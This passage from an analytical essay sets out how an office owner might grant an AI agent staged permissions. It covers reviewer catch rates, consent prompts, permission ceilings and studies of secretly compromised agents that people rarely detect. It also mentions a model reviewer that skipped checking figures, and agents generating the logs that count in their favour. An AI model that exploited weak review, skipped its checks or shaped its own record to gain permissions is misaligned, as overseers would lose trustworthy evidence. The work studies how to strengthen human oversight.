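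A committee might help in another way, since no member has to deliver the bad news alone. It could also make things worse if each member expects somebody else to raise the problem. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues didn't examine committees' decisions, so their results support using several supervisors but can't show whether a committee is more willing to hold a trainee back. A direct test would give the same borderline portfolios to committees and individual supervisors and compare how often each refused to promote the trainee.

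The shop owner has less reason for this kind of reluctance, because she doesn't have to disappoint her agent in person and it can't appeal. If she is reluctant, it is more likely because she would have to take work back.

### From trainees to agents

Supervisors disagree with one another, and recent cases influence their judgment. Both findings are about the people judging, so they probably also apply to people who judge AI agents. Conclusions about the trainees are harder to apply to agents.

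In Taiwan, residents who did well in one activity usually did well in others. Only 2.0% of the variation came from particular residents being better or worse at particular activities, against 26.9% from general differences among residents. These shares imply a correlation between a resident's underlying ratings in any two activities of:

26.9 / (26.9 + 2.0) ≈ 0.93

A resident's ratings in the eleven activities tend to rise together, partly because residents advance in all of them with seniority. Supervisors who think well of a resident may also rate her highly at everything. Even so, residents share a medical education that prepares them for all eleven activities, so a good rating in one is some evidence about the others. An agent's good record at editing is weaker evidence about how it will handle payments. Even for residents, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating ratings in some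 activities as enough to entrust a resident with all of them.

A resident's skill also persists. The median resident in Taiwan had 87 ratings, and a rating from last month still describes much the same person today. An agent's record can suddenly lose much of its value if the supplier replaces the model, or if someone adds a tool or changes an instruction.

Supervisors can also question a trainee in person. A senior doctor might ask a trainee what she would do if the patient's blood pressure fell, then watch her do it on the next shift. The owner can ask her agent similar questions, but a sensible answer about refunds is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a real one. Her advantage over the doctor is that she can run the agent through the same difficult case many times without putting a customer at risk.

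A formal entrustment decision covers one trainee, while a single grant of autonomy may cover many copies of an agent. Suppose an agent answers 40 customer emails a day and mishandles one in 100. An owner who checks the log every five days will find about two bad replies, or about 50 if 25 such copies work under the same grant.

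## Designing the stages and choosing the reviewer

Suppose the shop has grown into an office of ten people, and the owner wants an agent to handle correspondence and order supplies. She plans five stages: reading, drafting, writing to colleagues, writing to customers, and spending. For each stage, she has to decide what the agent may do, what evidence is needed first, who decides whether to grant permission, when the permission expires, and what would make her withdraw it.

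The table gives one possible set of answers. The letter after each choice shows the basis for expecting it to improve people's decisions: A for a study of people and agents, F for research in another field, and U for untested.

| Stage | Scope | Evidence needed first | Who decides | Expiry | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Shared inbox and order files, no private messages (A) | A trial on copied files (U) | Owner (U) | 12 months (U) | It opens an excluded folder (F) |
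| Draft | Replies that an employee sends (A) | 20 accurate summaries (U) | Owner (U) | 12 months (U) | Factual errors in more than 3 of 60 drafts (F) |
| Send internally | Colleagues only (U) | 60 sound internal drafts (F) | A colleague who doesn't supervise the agent (F) | 6 months (U) | Errors in more than 3 of 60 messages (F) |
| Send externally | Existing customers, no refunds or attachments (A) | 600 sound customer drafts (F) | Two people judging separately (F) | 3 months, or a change of model (U) | Any leak of private data, or more than 3 other errors in 600 (F) |
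| Spend | $50 an order and $200 a month, listed suppliers (U) | 30 sensible order proposals (F) | Owner and bookkeeper, judging separately (F) | 3 months, or a change of model (U) | Any order from an unlisted supplier (F) |

Agent studies support only some of the limits on scope. In Yan's simulated day with an assistant, only 35.3% of participants asked about every action let it read private messages. Long and colleagues' participants were much more comfortable with drafting than with sending, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers often approved attachments they should have stopped. The limits could be even narrower if access were defined by operation as well as by data set, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends. An agent might then be allowed only to read certain rows of a table.

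The ideas of requiring separate evidence for each activity and using more than one judge come from medical training. The idea of having the owner set grounds for withdrawal in advance comes from experiments on escalation of commitment. The numbers of drafts are calculated, and they depend on how well somebody checks the drafts.

### A clean record under weak review

Six hundred sound drafts are good evidence only if a reviewer would have noticed the unsound ones. Suppose the agent fails in 2% of its actions, the reviewer catches a share c of the failures, and nobody discovers the rest later. The chance that 100 actions look spotless is:

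(1 − 0.02c)¹⁰⁰

The agent has a 13% chance of passing the test if the reviewer catches every failure. The same agent's chance rises to 76% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of failures, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands.

When a reviewer finds no failures in n actions, the 3/n rule bounds only the rate of failures the reviewer would catch. If the reviewer catches a fraction c of failures, the bound on the rate of all failures is 3/(cn). After 100 actions with no failures found, that bound is 3% with perfect review and 22% with a catch rate of 13.6%.

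Weak review also makes it harder to tell a good agent from a bad one. Suppose half of the agents the owner might have bought fail on 2% of actions and the other half on 0.1%. If the reviewer catches every failure and finds none in 100 actions, there is an 87% chance that the owner has one of the better agents. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of failures, the same clean record gives a 56% chance, slightly above the initial 50%.

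In a real office, some missed failures come to light later. A customer who receives the wrong price will probably complain, but one who receives a stranger's address may not. The owner could wait a few weeks before counting a message as sound, and add complaints and returned orders to the record. This would help only with failures that bother someone enough to complain or return an order.

She can also measure the catch rate directly by planting errors among the drafts. If the reviewer finds all of 20 planted errors, he probably misses no more than about 15% of errors like those, by the 3/n rule. The planted errors need to resemble the ones she fears, because a reviewer who spots every wrong date may still overlook a confidential attachment. She should also spread them out, because a burst of errors can make a reviewer more attentive for a while, and the test would then overstate how much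 he catches on an ordinary day.

### More at stake, more evidence

A wrong figure in a message to a colleague might cost $5 to put right. The same mistake in a message to a customer might cost $500. After 60 clean actions the failure rate could still be 5%, which for internal messages means an average loss of up to:

0.05 × $5 = $0.25

Keeping the average loss the same for customer messages requires a bound of 0.05%, a hundred times lower, and therefore 6,000 clean actions instead of 60. An office that sends 20 customer emails a day would need 300 working days to reach 6,000, even if the reviewer missed nothing. If the reviewer caught 45% of failures, the office would need more than 13,000 emails.

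Reducing the loss is more practical. If the agent can't promise refunds or attach files, the worst likely mistake might cost $50, and 600 clean drafts would be enough. The office could collect those in 30 working days.

Spending is harder because purchases are less frequent. At ten orders a month, 600 proposals would take five years. The 30 proposals in the table are weak evidence because they are consistent with a failure rate of 10%. The protection therefore has to come mainly from the cap, which limits losses to $200 a month however often the agent fails. If the owner later considers raising the cap, she should compare the new figure with the original $200 as well as with the current limit.

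### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can only catch a problem he can recognise from the prompt. Hossain and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt, including their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original instructions, shows the exact action that will run, and adds one sentence linking the action to what happened before. In their invoice example, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The sentence doesn't label this a violation, so he still has to compare it with the instruction to send only totals. He can open the logged events behind the sentence and check them.

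The 80 volunteers, who were unpaid, made 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
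| The same facts with linked consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The short description often left out the facts that made a request unsafe.

The benefit of linking the consequences is uncertain. After adjustment, people with the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. They were also about five seconds faster, a somewhat firmer result. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, so one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

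The study was not preregistered, each group had only 20 people, and every consequence statement they saw was accurate. A wrong statement could make a reviewer more confident in a bad request. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements.

Better prompts would also make the agent's record more informative. If an agent fails 2% of the time, the chance that a reviewer would find no failures in 100 actions is about 40% at the catch rate for the short description and 22% at the rate for linked consequences. Even 22% is still well above the 13% under perfect review.

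### Whether confidence carries to the next task

Each stage of the ladder requires fresh evidence, but the reviewer may carry over confidence from the last one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this with 240 US adults in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Participants used a simulated AI to find grammar errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

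Each task had ten questions. For each one, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and rated how likely the AI was to be right next time. People who ended one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next task 3 to 4 points more confident.

At least part of this carry-over came from experience with the AI, because the order of the tasks was random and, when the analysis left out people's earlier ratings, the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted their confidence at the start of the next. Some of it could still be temperament, since an optimistic person may give high ratings throughout.

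Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system's poor performance on one task is some reason to expect poor performance on another. Whether a carry-over of one third is too much depends on how closely the system's abilities are correlated, which participants had little way of knowing.

The carry-over is a bigger problem when the next task has higher stakes. If good drafts raise an employee's confidence from 60 to 90, the study suggests that he would start the sending stage 9 to 12 points more confident than he otherwise would. Within each task, participants also changed their ratings only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. An error that ought to lower the employee's confidence by 10 points might lower it by 5.

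People who were more confident in the AI also let it answer more often. But they decided one question at a time, with at most a small bonus at stake, and nobody granted a lasting permission. So the experiment is good evidence that confidence spreads between tasks, but weaker evidence that permissions do. The owner could put the relevant record at the top of each request, for example "600 customer drafts checked, no emails yet sent without review", though nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

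### Permissions predicted from past approvals

Software could also learn from the reviewer's past decisions and answer new requests for him. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a system from the choices of people who imagined training a personal assistant. It combines a person's past answers with those of people who made similar choices, and it predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

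That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answered "share" would have been right in 69% of the decisions in the data. In 15.2% of the cases where people had refused, the system wrongly predicted that they would share. In 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, it would share data against the person's wishes about 47 times.

Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only the requests it was most certain about, but it then answered about a quarter of the requests and left the rest to the person. For payment details, accuracy was only 59.1%, mostly because the system withheld details that people would have shared.

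The test also left out the hardest cases. Wu and colleagues counted only "always share" and "never share" as correct answers and dropped the many decisions in which people had asked to be consulted next time. A reviewer who wants to be consulted about customer emails would probably give that answer often.

A system that perfectly predicted a reviewer's decisions would also copy the reviewer's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that perfectly predicted Anthropic's testers would approve 86% of dangerous commands. The study shows that people's choices are fairly predictable, which could save them time on low-risk requests, but it provides no evidence that their past approvals are a good basis for promoting an agent.

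### Proposals for earned autonomy

Several proposals would instead widen an agent's permissions as its performance improves. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, describe four stages, from an agent that only advises to one that works alone under human policies. They want each advance to depend on measured improvement, and support this by analogy with self-driving cars. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) has nearly the same stages. The analogy is only partly helpful, because an agent that moves from drafting to spending money takes on a new job, whereas a car that steers itself is doing more of the same one.

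*The Digital Apprentice* gives a more exact rule for the evidence needed before a person authorises a promotion. An agent can advance in a skill only if its correction rate is lower than it was three review periods earlier and below a fixed limit. If a validated quality score is available, enough of the agent's outputs must also pass it.

The comparison with earlier periods creates two problems. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that had needed no corrections in either period. And a reviewer who gradually stops reading will produce the falling correction rate that the rule requires for promotion. The proposal acknowledges that few corrections may mean a careless reviewer, and recommends planted checks for that reason. Its pilot doesn't test this remedy, because a language model, rather than reviewers, scored the agent's outputs.

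*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates a score from trust (T), stability (S) and risk (R), each between 0 and 1:

0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R

An agent moves up only after three high scores in a row, but a single sharp drop can move it down. Because the score is a sum, high trust can offset high risk. An agent with maximum trust, stability and risk gets a score of 0.6, the same as one with trust of 0.6, maximum stability and no risk. An owner deciding about payments would probably want to treat those two agents differently. The proposal doesn't evaluate which permissions belong to which level.

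A limit that good performance can't raise avoids some of these problems. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that the user set this limit when she grants a permission. The agent can earn more freedom within the limit, but only a new decision by the user can raise it. They argue that a record of competent work doesn't show that an agent will resist hidden instructions, and that the agent itself often produces the test results and logs that count in its favour.

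Their second safeguard is a list of changes that leave the permission in force. A new model, tool or set of remembered instructions suspends the permission unless that kind of change is on the list. Moving from drafting to sending can count as such a change even when the software stays the same. For this reason, under the table's rule, permission to write to customers expires when the model changes.

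Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if the monitoring software intercepts every relevant action and correctly assesses its possible effects. The proof doesn't cover the person who sets the ceiling. If she approves the request to set it as carelessly as any other, the software will enforce a limit that is far too high.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests minimum observation periods, spending limits that rise in stages, and withdrawing autonomy faster than it is granted. It leaves experiments on staged expansion to future work. These designs are sensible, and the ladder is partly based on them, but none of the proposals includes evidence that people make better decisions under such rules.

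### Choosing the reviewer

Expertise helps people judge an agent's work, but may not help them notice that someone has tampered with the agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while they analysed data with an agent. Experts broke the agent's plans into parts and questioned its results, while novices tended to accept what it gave them.

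*Are You Sure?* (2026) asked 303 people to complete tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With only a general warning at the start, technical professionals noticed something wrong in 6.8% of cases and other users in 9.6%. The researchers call this an "Expert's Paradox", but the evidence that professionals did worse is weak. If each case were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −2 to 7.5 percentage points, which includes zero. The paper also reports the sizes of its three warning groups inconsistently, as about 100 each and as 183, 60 and 60. It is safer to conclude that both groups rarely noticed anything wrong.

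Interrupting people seemed to help more than expertise did. When an alert stopped the work and required a response, 25.0% of people noticed a problem, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only the general warning. An office can use such alerts only if its software can recognise suspicious behaviour.

For the office agent, the bookkeeper is a good judge of whether an order makes sense, and the employee who answers customers can tell whether a reply is accurate. Neither is necessarily good at spotting a leak of private data. The owner might also avoid choosing two reviewers who readily trust automation, because participants in Biswas and colleagues' study began 8.4 points more confident in the AI for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

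In this ladder, the employee who supervises the agent collects the evidence, and a colleague decides whether to promote the agent. Someone who didn't grant the earlier permissions has less reason to defend them, although the research on banks suggests that newcomers may be cautious only because they know less.

Two reviewers help most when they judge separately. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two professionals labelled the same agent outputs without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settled disagreements. The two professionals agreed on 34 of 40 borderline cases. A single reviewer would have decided the other six without knowing they were open to dispute.

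A second reviewer is not always the best use of time. Suppose two people see the short description from the consent study, and either of them can stop a request. If their mistakes were independent, together they would approve:

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% of unsafe requests

0.917 × 0.917 ≈ 84% of legitimate ones

Two reviewers reading the short description would take about 33 seconds combined. One reviewer given linked consequences took the same time and approved 24% of unsafe requests and 86% of legitimate ones. In practice, the pair would probably compare less well, because the short description hides the same facts from both. For routine requests, the owner should improve the prompt before adding a second reviewer, and save the second reviewer for promotions.

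Using a model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem of attention. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed financial drafts and could look up figures to check them. When the error rate was 2%, the model checked no figures in about three of four reviews. The test covered only one model and isn't direct evidence about people.

### The price of the safeguards

Every safeguard takes time, blocks some legitimate work, or does both. The figures for prompts below come from the consent study, and the others assume a person spends 33 seconds checking each item.

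| Safeguard | Extra time | Extra legitimate work refused or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Full log instead of a short description | 22 seconds a request | About 4 requests in 100 |
| Linked consequences instead of a short description | 17 seconds a request | About 6 requests in 100 |
| A second reviewer with a short description | 16 seconds a request | Up to 8 requests in 100 |
| A test with 20 planted errors | 11 minutes a test | None directly |
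| Renewal after a check of 60 past actions | 33 minutes a renewal | The agent's work at that stage, if the renewal is late |
| A $200 monthly cap | Little, until the agent reaches it | Purchases above the cap |

Whether linked consequences are worth the cost depends on the stage. Suppose the agent asks to send 1,000 emails, 10 of them unsafe, and the reviewer behaves as people did in the consent study. With the short description, he would approve five or six of the unsafe emails. With linked consequences, he would approve two or three, but spend nearly five more hours and refuse about 60 more legitimate emails. If his time costs $30 an hour and each needless refusal costs $1, stopping three more unsafe emails costs about $200, or $65 each.

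That is far too much for internal messages, where a mistake costs $5, but clearly worth paying for customer emails that could lose $500. For the restricted customer emails in the ladder, where the worst likely mistake costs $50, it is slightly too much on these figures alone. The owner might still pay it for the first 600 drafts, because careful review also gives her a record she can trust. After that, she could check a sample. The calculation probably overstates how many unsafe emails reviewers would catch with either kind of prompt, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and people are likely to miss a larger share when only one email in a hundred is unsafe.
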